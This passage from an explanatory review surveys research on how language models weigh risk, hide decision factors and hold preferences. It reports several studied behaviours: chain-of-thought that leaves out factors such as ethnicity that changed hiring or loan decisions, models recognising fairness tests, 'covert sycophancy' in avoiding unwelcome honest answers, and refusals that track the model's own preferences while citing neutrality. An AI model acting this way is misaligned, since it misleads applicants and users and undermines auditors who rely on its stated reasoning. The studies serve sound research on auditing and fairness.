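On the preference questions, larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers. Claude 3 Opus matched the typical human answer on four of the six, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku on three, and the older Claude 2 on one. On the belief questions, which test whether people update their beliefs correctly, larger and more advanced models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two.

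Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models learn human preferences from training on human feedback, while their extra data and computing power help them find the statistically correct answer to questions about beliefs. The study did not test these explanations. It also used only six preference questions, so one answer can make a model look noticeably more or less human. The famous questions may also have appeared in the models' training text.

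The preference results seem to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose larger models were closer to expected value. Training for reasoning may matter more than size. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models and 360 people choose between gambles for themselves. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect maximiser of expected payoff. For leading models built mainly for conversation, the correlation was below 0.5. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference. For people, the correlation was only 0.14, though the researchers had probably picked gambles on which people depart unusually far from expected payoff.

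Bini and colleagues published their study in January 2026, but the models they describe date from 2023 and 2024, before reasoning models became common. Their finding that larger models have more human-like preferences may not hold for current models.

### Models released in 2026

Models released up to July 2026 still imitate people poorly but describe their behavior much better. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared models with records of people playing economic games. They gave each model the rules, asked for a move, and measured how far its moves would have to shift on average, on a scale of 0 to 100, to match the spread of human moves. Separately, they asked each model to describe how a whole population would play.

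| Model | Distance when asked for a move | Distance when asked to describe the population |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.7 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |

These models evidently have fairly good information about how people play, but do not use it when asked to make a move. They may be playing the game for themselves, as the rival explanation of the gambling results predicts.

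In one game, which tests attitudes to risk, a player decides how many of 100 boxes to open, knowing that one contains a bomb that destroys the winnings. Eleven of the 14 general-purpose models, from several companies, differed from people by the same amount, 17.7 points. This suggests that all eleven gave the same number every time. The number was probably 50, which maximises expected winnings, while people's answers varied widely.

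Expected value does not explain all the differences between models and people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons, found that models were often fairer or more cooperative than people in bargaining and cooperation games, whereas a purely selfish, rational player would usually be less so. Models may therefore resemble an idealised person, who calculates correctly and shares generously, more than a rational person in the economist's sense.

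In some tasks, particularly those involving risk, language models in 2026 still seem to assume by default that people choose rationally. This doesn't seem to be a fixed belief about people, because the same models answer more accurately when asked directly how people vary.

### Advising and acting for people

Suppose the office assistant from the start can book a flexible train ticket for 60 pounds or a fixed one for 45. There is a 20 per cent chance that the meeting will move and the traveller will need a new ticket for another 50 pounds. The fixed ticket has an expected cost of 45 + 0.2 × 50 = 55 pounds, so an assistant that assumes people go by expected value will book it. That is the wrong ticket for a traveller who would pay the extra five pounds to avoid the risk.

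The assistant could also misread the traveller's own bookings. If it assumes that the traveller goes by expected value and sees them buy the flexible ticket, it will infer that they put the chance of a change above 30 per cent, because only then does the fixed ticket cost more on average. It would mistake a dislike of risk for a belief about the meeting, the same confusion of values and beliefs that arises in diagnosis. It might then reassure the traveller that meetings rarely move, which the traveller already knows.

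Recommending the option with the best expected value can still be good advice. Over a hundred such trips, fixed tickets would save about 500 pounds on average, which a frequent traveller might want to know. An assistant that only gives advice can recommend the fixed ticket and let the traveller refuse, but one that books without asking has to predict what this traveller would choose.

Results also depend on which model is used, as they did for emergency referrals. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reports that models differ in their aversion to risk and loss, and that they are more susceptible than people to nudges, which are small changes in how a seller presents the options.

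Showing the assistant a person's past choices helps only somewhat. When Huang and colleagues gave models a player's earlier moves in the same game, even the best model's prediction of the next move was off by an average of 17.7 points out of 100. For a decision like the train ticket, asking the traveller how much extra they would pay for a ticket they can change would be more reliable.

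## Factors that sway hiring and loan decisions but go unmentioned

A job applicant rejected by a language model may never learn what counted against them. An employer or lender can read the chain of thought that the model writes before each decision, but this reveals unfair decisions only if the reasoning mentions whatever changed them. Researchers can test whether it does by editing one detail of an application, checking whether the decision changes, and then looking for that detail in the reasoning.

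### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

An early demonstration, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, used a pattern much like the first-in-the-list rule for train tickets. They reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one was always in the same position. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked whichever option was in that position, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the order. When the option in that position was wrong, the models still wrote detailed arguments for it.

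Newer models trained to reason at length before answering also fail to mention some of what influences their answers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues added hints to questions, such as a statement that the answer is C. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights. Acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low figures from 2025 do not hold for every model. The rates also depend on how researchers judge acknowledgement. Three automatic methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

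How often people see an acknowledgement also depends on which text they read. Reasoning models produce a long thinking text and then a shorter answer for the user. By a simple keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the thinking texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined this gap in 10,506 cases from the same 12 models. The share of cases with a hint acknowledged in the thinking text but not in the answer ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash.

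Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an omission does not make reasoning false. A chain of thought compresses a very large computation into a few paragraphs, so it can be accurate and still leave things out. They found that a hint can influence the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. Allowing the models more computation also made them mention hints far more often, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. This is a good reason not to call every such omission a fabrication. It is little comfort to an employer who reads the reasoning to find out whether an applicant's race mattered, because an incomplete account can hide that as well as a false one. (Reasoning can also mislead by including an invalid justification, as it did in the cyber test discussed later.)

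### Searching for factors nobody listed in advance

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for ordinary details, rather than planted hints, that change a model's decisions about job applicants, loans and university places without appearing in its reasoning. They call a detail an "unverbalized bias" if adding it shifts the model's decisions in one direction by more than chance would explain, and the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changes.

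"Bias" here means only a systematic shift. A model that favours applicants who speak Spanish is biased in this sense, but an employer with Spanish-speaking customers may want that preference. Arcuschin and colleagues let users of the method judge whether a shift is unfair.

Earlier audits usually began with a list of suspected factors, such as race and gender. Arcuschin and colleagues instead sorted the applications for each task into 10 groups with similar text, took three from each group, and asked OpenAI's o3 model what in them might sway a biased reader. Because o3 saw the applications but not the tested models' decisions, it could not fit its guesses to the results. It proposed 647 factors across the three tasks. The researchers removed duplicates and those they could not vary cleanly, leaving 321.

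Another model then wrote two versions of each application, one that strengthened the factor and one that weakened or removed it. To vary gender, for example, it changed "He/him" to "She/her" or Neil to Neila. The model under test judged each version separately, writing out its reasoning before it accepted or rejected the applicant.

When the two decisions in a pair differed, GPT-5-mini checked whether the reasoning cited the factor. Dismissing religion as irrelevant counted as citing it, but merely repeating that an applicant is Hindu did not. On 100 responses that two of the researchers had also labelled, GPT-5-mini agreed with the human label 84 per cent of the time. Its errors more often involved finding a citation where there was none, which would make the method miss some biases rather than report false ones.

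### Telling a shift from chance

The models' answers were partly random, so some decisions would differ between versions even if the factor had no influence. To allow for this, Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which dates from 1947 and considers only the pairs in which the decision flipped. If the factor makes no difference, flips should be equally common in both directions. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the factor, and $c$ the number in which it accepts only the version without it. The test statistic is

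$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If a researcher tests 1,000 pairs, and 60 flip in favour of the factor while 30 flip against it, the statistic is $30^2/90 = 10$. The probability of a value at least this large would be about 0.0016 if the factor had no effect. The other 910 pairs don't affect the statistic, but they count towards the size of the shift, which is $(60-30)/1{,}000$, or 3 percentage points.

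Whether 0.0016 is convincing depends on how many factors the researcher tested. Someone who tests 50 irrelevant factors and accepts any result with a probability below 0.05 has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction lowers the limit by dividing 0.05 by the number of factors. The result from the 1,000 pairs passes with 20 factors, where the limit is 0.0025, but fails with 50, where it is 0.001. Arcuschin and colleagues tested enough factors to need limits between about 0.0003 and 0.0016, so this result would barely pass even the most lenient of them.

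Because the limit is so strict, the method will miss many small effects, and its list of factors will be too short. Arcuschin and colleagues also describe the sizes of the shifts they report as lower bounds, which is doubtful. A factor with a modest effect is more likely to pass the limit when chance has exaggerated that effect, so the reported shifts will tend to be too large.

### What shifted the decisions

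The hiring task used 1,336 résumés, and the loan and admissions tasks used 2,500 and 1,500 synthetic applications. The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B, and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. The researchers found 52 unverbalized biases across the three tasks, counting different ways of varying the same factor as separate biases. These biases shifted decisions by 1.5 to 6 percentage points, with an average of 3.4. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minority applicants. The table gives an example of each main kind of bias.

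| Favoured applicants | Model and task | Shift in acceptance (points) | Factor cited when the decision flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Ethnic minority | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Women | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Spanish speakers | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Formal writers | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 | 2.4% |
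| Writers of flawless English | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 | 1.0% |

In one pair from the religion test, the two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude rejected one, citing debts that were too high for the applicant's income, and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same debts. It did not mention religion either time. In a pair from the ethnicity test, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude found the income suspiciously high for the job and raised the possibility of fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but treated it as a strength when the application described him as African American.

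Earlier manual audits had not covered the last three factors in the table. The preference for Spanish speakers might reflect the value of a second language or the ethnic associations of Spanish in particular. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers added fluency in Spanish, French, German or Mandarin to applications judged by four other models. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and 2 points. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points with one model and by 2.5 or less with the rest. These results fit the ethnic explanation better, but each comparison used only 200 pairs and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

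The table lists influences the models rarely cited, not the largest ones. Good English shifted hiring decisions by 21.5 points in a follow-up test, but the model cited it in 79 per cent of its reasoning, so it did not count as unmentioned. Models seem to cite most of what influences them. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a version of the same base model without its reasoning training. For both models, about 97 per cent of the factors that significantly shifted loan decisions were cited often enough to exceed the 30 per cent limit. Reading the reasoning would therefore reveal most of the influences the method can detect, though not the ones an auditor might most want to know about.

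A model can also have few unverbalized biases just because it mentions demographics openly. Grok mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In admissions, it sometimes counted an applicant's background in their favour and had no unverbalized biases. This openness makes Grok easier to check than the other models, but not necessarily fairer.

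### Where the method can go wrong

The method can't find a factor unless o3 or a person proposes it. Arcuschin and colleagues tested its sensitivity by instructing Gemma 3 27B to secretly favour certain applicants, and the method detected 34 of 40 such biases. But they chose those biases from factors on o3's list, so the test doesn't measure how many factors the list omits. People who know a field can help by adding factors that o3 overlooks.

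Edits can also change more than one thing. In one pair from the test of formal writing, the casual applicant wanted a holiday loan to relax and have a great time, while the formal applicant wanted one so that the family could recharge and make lasting memories. Gemma approved only the formal version, but it could have been responding to the mention of family rather than the tone. The researchers had another model look for such problems, and it rejected 42 per cent of the factors that remained after they removed duplicates, but some problems, like this one, still got through.

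In a further experiment, the researchers rewrote the edits for nine hiring factors three times and tested them on Gemma 3 12B. Presenting the applicant as Black raised acceptance by an average of 2.2 points, and a more professional email address raised it by 2.0. The shift for race is less acceptable, because race should not count at all, whereas an email address might reasonably count a little. But the similar sizes suggest that Gemma responds slightly to many details and that the effect of race is not unusual in size.

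The 30 per cent limit is a choice, but moving it a little would not change much because models usually cited a factor either very often or hardly ever. Among 1,185 combinations of factor and model with flipped decisions, only 8.2 per cent had citation rates between 20 and 40 per cent.

Random flips are a more serious problem for the limit. In the example with 60 flips in the factor's favour and 30 against it, the 30 may be due to chance. If so, chance should also account for about 30 of the 60, and the factor made the difference in only a third of the 90 flips. A model that cited the factor exactly when it made the difference would cite it in 33 per cent of the flips, and the factor would only just avoid being labelled "unverbalized".

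The published figures for religion imply roughly 220 flips in favour of minority applicants and 130 against. By the same reasoning, religion made the difference in about a quarter of these flips, so even a candid model would cite it at a rate below the 30 per cent limit. Claude cited it in 12.4 per cent, which is lower than a candid model's rate but not dramatically so. The evidence on ethnicity is much stronger. The figures imply about 120 flips one way and 30 the other, so a candid model would have cited ethnicity in around 60 per cent of cases. Claude cited it in 1.7 per cent.

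A single pair proves little, because Claude might have judged the janitor's income differently even if it had read the same application twice. Only the imbalance across many pairs shows that ethnicity had an effect.

### Race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, searched models' activations for the cause of such shifts. They had models decide which job applicants to interview and instructed the models not to discriminate. With a plain prompt, interview rates hardly differed by race or gender. When the prompt also included realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

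Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the applicant's apparent race or gender. None of its reasoning for those résumés mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then altered how four open models represented race and gender. At each layer, they averaged a model's activations for White applicants and for Black applicants in a separate set of simple, artificial decisions. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction $u$ of length 1 that tracks race. For an activation $v$, the product $\langle v,u\rangle$ measures how far it lies along that direction. If $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups, the edited activation is

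$$v' = v - (\langle v,u\rangle - b)\,u$$

If White applicants average 2 along this direction and Black applicants average 6, the edit sets every applicant's value to the midpoint, 4, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

The edit usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to under 1 percentage point, and always to under 2.5. It lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit changed only a model's position along the race and gender directions, so the gaps must have depended on information in those directions. When résumés indicated race only through membership of a college's alumni group, models favoured applicants linked to historically Black colleges, such as Morehouse, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. An edit derived from other signs of race shrank this gap, which suggests the models were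 inferring race rather than just judging the colleges' prestige.

This is better evidence of cause than paired edits alone can provide, but the study did not show that any single model both depends on an internal signal of race and leaves race out of its reasoning. The researchers could edit the internals of only open models, from the Gemma and Mistral families, and they looked for mentions of race and gender in the reasoning of commercial models such as Claude.

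*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft by two Bank of England researchers, argues that a model can carry a racial signal internally even when its decisions look fair. The researchers gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White Americans. Approval rates did not differ, but the model's activations did, especially in later layers. When the researchers magnified this difference and added it back at sensitive layers, they reversed nearly all decisions of one kind. The effect was much weaker in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5, the stronger and weaker directions were swapped.

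They conclude that testing only a model's decisions is not enough. However, they added the signal at up to 40 times its average strength, which shows what it can do when amplified but not that it affects ordinary applications. The result is a better reason to worry about deliberate tampering than about Gemma's default decisions.

### Newer models and other measures of bias

Models released in 2026 may be less sensitive to names. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.5 points in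 one direction to 0.2 in the other, which rules out a shift of 3 points in this setting.

This result does not rule out a gap elsewhere. The prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gap until they added realistic details. Most of the models answered without reasoning first. The newer models may be fairer, or the test may have been too simple to reveal a difference.

When models ranked four applicants, being listed first improved an applicant's position by 0.11 places on average, at least as much as any effect of race or gender. The models also showed evaluation awareness, meaning that they recognised they were being tested. When four applications differed only in the names, the models always ranked them equally, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 per cent of the time. But they also always ranked applications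 equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties may just reflect identical qualifications. Arcuschin and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the model the two versions of an application separately, so that it could not compare them.

The direction of a bias can also change with the question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé and rated her more qualified, but recommended paying her less. An auditor who asked only about hiring would conclude that the models favour women.

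The groups that models favour can also change with the setting. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés designed for Singapore, which still contained clues such as languages and hobbies. Men whose résumés suggested a Chinese or Caucasian background did better than women whose résumés suggested a Malay or Indian one. Asking models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the gap, and widened it in some models. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected models in favour of women and minorities, but they did not test this. The Singapore results show that any such overcorrection does not extend to every group and country.

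### Stereotypes and the length of reasoning

The length of a model's output can reveal information that the text doesn't state. Psychologists measure people's automatic associations with the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or faces by pressing keys and are typically faster when the pairings fit a stereotype. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, adapted the test for language models. They told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the other way round, and counted the tokens it used to reason about each name.

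Across ten such tests, o3-mini used 53 per cent more reasoning tokens on average when the pairings went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B generally showed the same pattern, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on the tests of race and gender. Claude mentioned the Implicit Association Test by its initials in about 16 per cent of its reasoning, but Lee and Lai found that this recognition did not explain the reversal.

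Extra reasoning is weak evidence about decisions, because the instructions told the models which answer to give. The same pattern appeared when models sorted flowers and insects as pleasant or unpleasant, so it may reflect any departure from familiar word pairings. Reasoning may even weaken some stereotypes. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some models chose fewer stereotyped pairings when they reasoned first, in a test that didn't tell them which words to match with which social groups. To find out whether an association affects who gets a job, researchers would still need to change the applicant's social group in an application and see whether the decision changes.

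## Whether preferences between tasks and causes predict behaviour

In the hiring and loan tests, researchers varied an application and recorded the decision. In much other research, they instead ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and arrange the outcomes on a single scale. The scale might show that a model ranks one charity, nationality or type of work above another, but the model may not act on that ranking. So far, such rankings have predicted models' advice well, but have predicted little about how well models do their work.

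### From pairwise choices to a scale

Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn such choices into a scale, gives each option a score $u$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

This is the logistic formula from the drug choices, with the difference in scores replacing the weighted sum. The odds of A over B are 7 to 3, and so are the odds of B over C. Because differences in scores add, the odds multiply, so the odds of A over C should be 49 to 9, a probability of about 84 per cent. If the model chose A over C only half the time, no set of scores could fit all three results. If the scale were right, chance could easily produce 75 per cent for A in 20 choices between A and C, but would be very unlikely to produce 50 per cent.

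A worse failure is a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that answered at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are cycles. Researchers also check whether scores fitted to some pairs predict held-out choices.

These tests measure only consistency. A model that always picked the alphabetically first option would never produce a cycle, and a scale would predict its choices perfectly. Coherent choices are evidence of a regular decision rule, but we need to know what else the rule affects before calling it a value.

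### The claim that models have value systems

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim of this kind in *Utility Engineering*, arguing that language models have coherent value systems and that larger models have more coherent ones. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and showed pairs of them to 23 models. For each pair, they asked the model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer and told it to answer only A or B.

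Their scale gives each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $s^2$. To compare two outcomes, it divides the gap between their averages by their combined spread:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2 + s_y^2}}, \qquad P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z)$$

The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, turns the result into a probability. The variances allow the model's valuations of some outcomes to be less settled than its valuations of others. They also make the scale harder to contradict. In the example above, the scale could fit almost any rate of choosing A over C from 70 to 100 per cent, but still not a rate of 50 per cent.

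Large models did well on the tests of coherence. In the later conference version, Mazeika and colleagues report that the scale predicted 92.0 per cent of GPT-4o's held-out choices, compared with 50.3 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. For the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples formed cycles.

The most widely discussed results were "exchange rates" between lives. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of people from different countries, and found that utility usually rose with the logarithm of the number:

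$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

Setting two countries' utilities equal shows how many lives in one country the model would treat as equivalent to one life in the other. For GPT-4o, this method gave a ratio of roughly ten lives from the United States to one from Japan. The same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

Exchange rates derived from logarithmic utility curves are very sensitive to small changes in utility. If two countries' curves have the same slope $a$ and differ only in height $b$, one life in the first country is worth $e^{(b_1 - b_2)/a}$ lives in the second. Halving the difference in height would reduce a rate of 10 to about 3 without changing which country ranks higher.

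### Wording, order and neutral answers

One critic reran the experiment after rewording each option to name both the people who would be saved and the people who would die. The original experiment had the model choose which state of the world it preferred, so the model could treat the options as two pieces of good news instead of a decision about who survives. With the new wording, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to 1.7, and from 5.9 Christian lives per atheist life to 1.4. The ranking of the groups stayed the same.

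Mazeika replied that the question was meant to compare states of the world against a baseline, and that spelling out the deaths describes different states, which could have different utilities. He also said that models do not have one utility function for every situation, and that letting them reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to one to one. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that answers to one kind of question are coherent, but it makes the exchange rates much less alarming. A reader who learns that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life will assume that the rate doesn't depend on the wording of the question.

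Smaller changes had less effect. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Mazeika and colleagues found strong correlations between the utilities obtained in seven languages, with typing errors, with different option labels, and after long passages about unrelated software problems. But a correlation stays the same if every gap between utilities shrinks by the same proportion. The ratio of American to Japanese lives could fall from 6 to below 2 while the correlation stayed at 1.

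The order of the options also mattered. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B, whichever outcome was listed there. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, so a model that always answered A counted as evenly divided. Averaging also made held-out choices easier to predict. They interpret favouring one position as a way to express indifference when the prompt allows only two answers. For example, GPT-4o always answered A when choosing between a car and 3,000 dollars, but not when the sum was 1,000 or 10,000 dollars.

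A small, constant lean towards A would produce the same pattern, because it would decide the choice only when the model had a weak preference between the options. Under either explanation, averaging is a sensible way to find out how a model ranks outcomes, but it is less useful for predicting what an assistant will do with a list in a fixed order, such as the train fares on the booking site.

Forced choices can also make a model seem more opinionated than it is. Some researchers have added answers such as "equal preference" or "depends" to see how often models would use them. Mazeika counters that indifferent people also have to pick something in a forced choice, and that the scale correctly records an even split as indifference. This works for a model whose answers split evenly, but a model that would have said "it depends" may still pick the same option every time, and the scale will record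 a firm preference. How much this matters varies with the subject. In the kidney experiment, the models rarely flipped a coin even when they could.

### Principles, games and choices in context

Economists test whether someone's choices fit a stable set of preferences by looking for contradictions, such as taking X when Y was available and later taking Y when X was available. According to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Seror found in 2024 that language models' moral choices were consistent with approximately stable preferences, as if a utility function guided them. Like the absence of cycles, this is evidence that a model is consistent within one kind of test, but it doesn't show whether the same preferences would appear in another.

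Gu and colleagues found large gaps between the general principles models stated and their choices in concrete scenes, which suggests that preferences between tasks and causes often would not predict behaviour. The researchers put each general question in ten different wordings, so one odd phrase can't explain the gaps. The gaps varied with the subject. For GPT-4.1, the average shift was 62 percentage points on questions about reciprocity and 20 on questions about equality and fairness. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 29 and 25. A developer therefore couldn't correct for the problem by assuming that every stated principle is equally unreliable.

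Some mismatches come from the questions, as with the nurse and the car. One question is whether people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when choosing a partner, but in the matching scene the model chooses as an invented man called Peter. The model can consistently believe that people in general choose one way and guess that Peter would choose another.

Small changes to a scene can also affect economic choices. In a Federal Reserve study, models became less egalitarian when the researchers hid the social context of the decision. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared standard questionnaires about social preferences with strategic games. Models appeared to care more about their partner's payoff and about the environment in the questionnaires than in the games. They showed little concern about inequality in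 either setting, which is further reason to doubt that a model has one fixed attitude to equality.

Psychologists and economists can use such questionnaires on people because earlier experiments linked people's answers to their behaviour in strategic settings. Researchers have to establish that link separately for language models.

### Twenty models that had to do the tasks they chose

In most of these studies, the model's choice has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead told models to choose one of two tasks and then do it. They argue that Gu and colleagues did not measure revealed preferences, because the choices in the concrete scenes were still hypothetical. They tested 20 models from ten companies, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

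In the first of three experiments, the models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms). Models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks that needed the same amount of text, and the difference was generally larger in more capable models.

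Wang and colleagues call this "tedium aversion", but the tedious tasks also have right answers, so a model that was avoiding errors might make the same choices. Sorting 160 words offers many more chances to make a mistake than sorting 80, while nobody can mark a metaphor wrong in the same way. Tedious tasks with no right answers, or creative ones with strict rules, would help separate the two explanations.

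For the second experiment, the researchers took 180 questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website, and sorted them into nine categories. They added a tenth category, "leisure", by letting models write whatever they liked and then using a language model to devise questions that would elicit similar texts. Each model saw 900 pairs of questions, chose one question from each pair and answered it.

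Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. All 20 tended to avoid ethical judgements and product recommendations. A model's favourite and least favourite categories were typically more than 600 points apart on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. With a 600-point gap, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that a model will choose its favourite category over its least favourite about 97 per cent of the time. The models largely agreed on how they ranked the categories, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between pairs of models.

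The preference for leisure may partly reflect how the questions were written. A language model wrote the leisure questions, whereas people wrote the others, and Wang and colleagues found that models favour well-written questions. Having a model rewrite the Quora questions in the same style would show how much of the preference remains.

Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. With other features held constant, these questions scored about 310 points lower, so a model would choose the other question in roughly 86 per cent of otherwise even pairings. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", since the model avoids telling the user something unpleasant by answering a different question. But a chatbot that is asked only one question cannot choose another, and the experiment did not test whether a model with this preference answers less honestly in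 that situation.

The third experiment used 180 work tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic assignments from 44 occupations. Models tended to favour professional, scientific and technical work over real estate, retail and finance. They agreed with each other less than they had about the questions, with typical correlations between 0.5 and 0.6. To save money, the researchers stopped each piece of work after 300 tokens, but the models had not been told this when they chose.

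As in *Utility Engineering*, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences. When Wang and colleagues excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation between capability and cycles weakened from −0.67 to −0.60 for the Quora questions, and was −0.25 for the work tasks, which is not statistically significant. They prefer to include those models because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever causes it. *Utility Engineering* instead averages out order effects and treats them as indifference, so a model that always picks the first task could look indifferent there but incoherent in Wang and colleagues' study.

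The study did not give the same models the same choices hypothetically, so it can't show how much having to do the work changed what they chose. Having to do the work gives a person a reason to choose carefully, but it is less clear that writing another 80 temperatures is any burden to a model. The choice does have a consequence even if a model suspects it is being tested, because it still has to do the task it picks.

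Wang and colleagues also gave the models free time. When the models could only write, they behaved much alike, and another model labelled 336 of their 400 essays "contemplative". When they had a command line and web search, they did different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. It would have been hard to predict from the essays alone what each model would do with tools.

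### Donation advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested more directly whether preferences in one setting predict behaviour in another. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they studied five leading models from two unnamed companies. They measured each model's preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, then observed its behaviour towards the same recipients in separate conversations.

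Rankings from pairwise choices correlated at 0.91 to 0.92 with rankings the models wrote out directly, so the preferences were highly consistent. The models could also rank the recipients alphabetically when asked, but that order was unrelated to their preferences, so they were not just choosing by alphabetical order.

Next, the models had to say which of two recipients a user should donate to. Their advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When a user asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

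This effect is real and occurs in a task people use chatbots for, but it is also the easiest kind of behaviour to predict, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" both require comparing the same two recipients. A model that rates one as doing more good could name it in both answers for that reason alone. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have made models more likely to use their own preferences.

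Preferences also predicted refusals. When Slama and colleagues removed the text that discouraged refusals, all five models refused more often when the choice involved less-preferred recipients, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. In three of the models, 96 to 99 per cent of refusals about the most-preferred recipients called the donation a personal decision, compared with 51 to 61 per cent for the least-preferred recipients, where appeals to neutrality were more common. Another model cited neutrality in about nine refusals out of ten, regardless of its preference for the recipient. A user who received one of these refusals could not tell that their choice of recipients had made it more likely.

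Slama and colleagues used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, to test whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They told the models that correct answers would help a user win prize money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear relationship.

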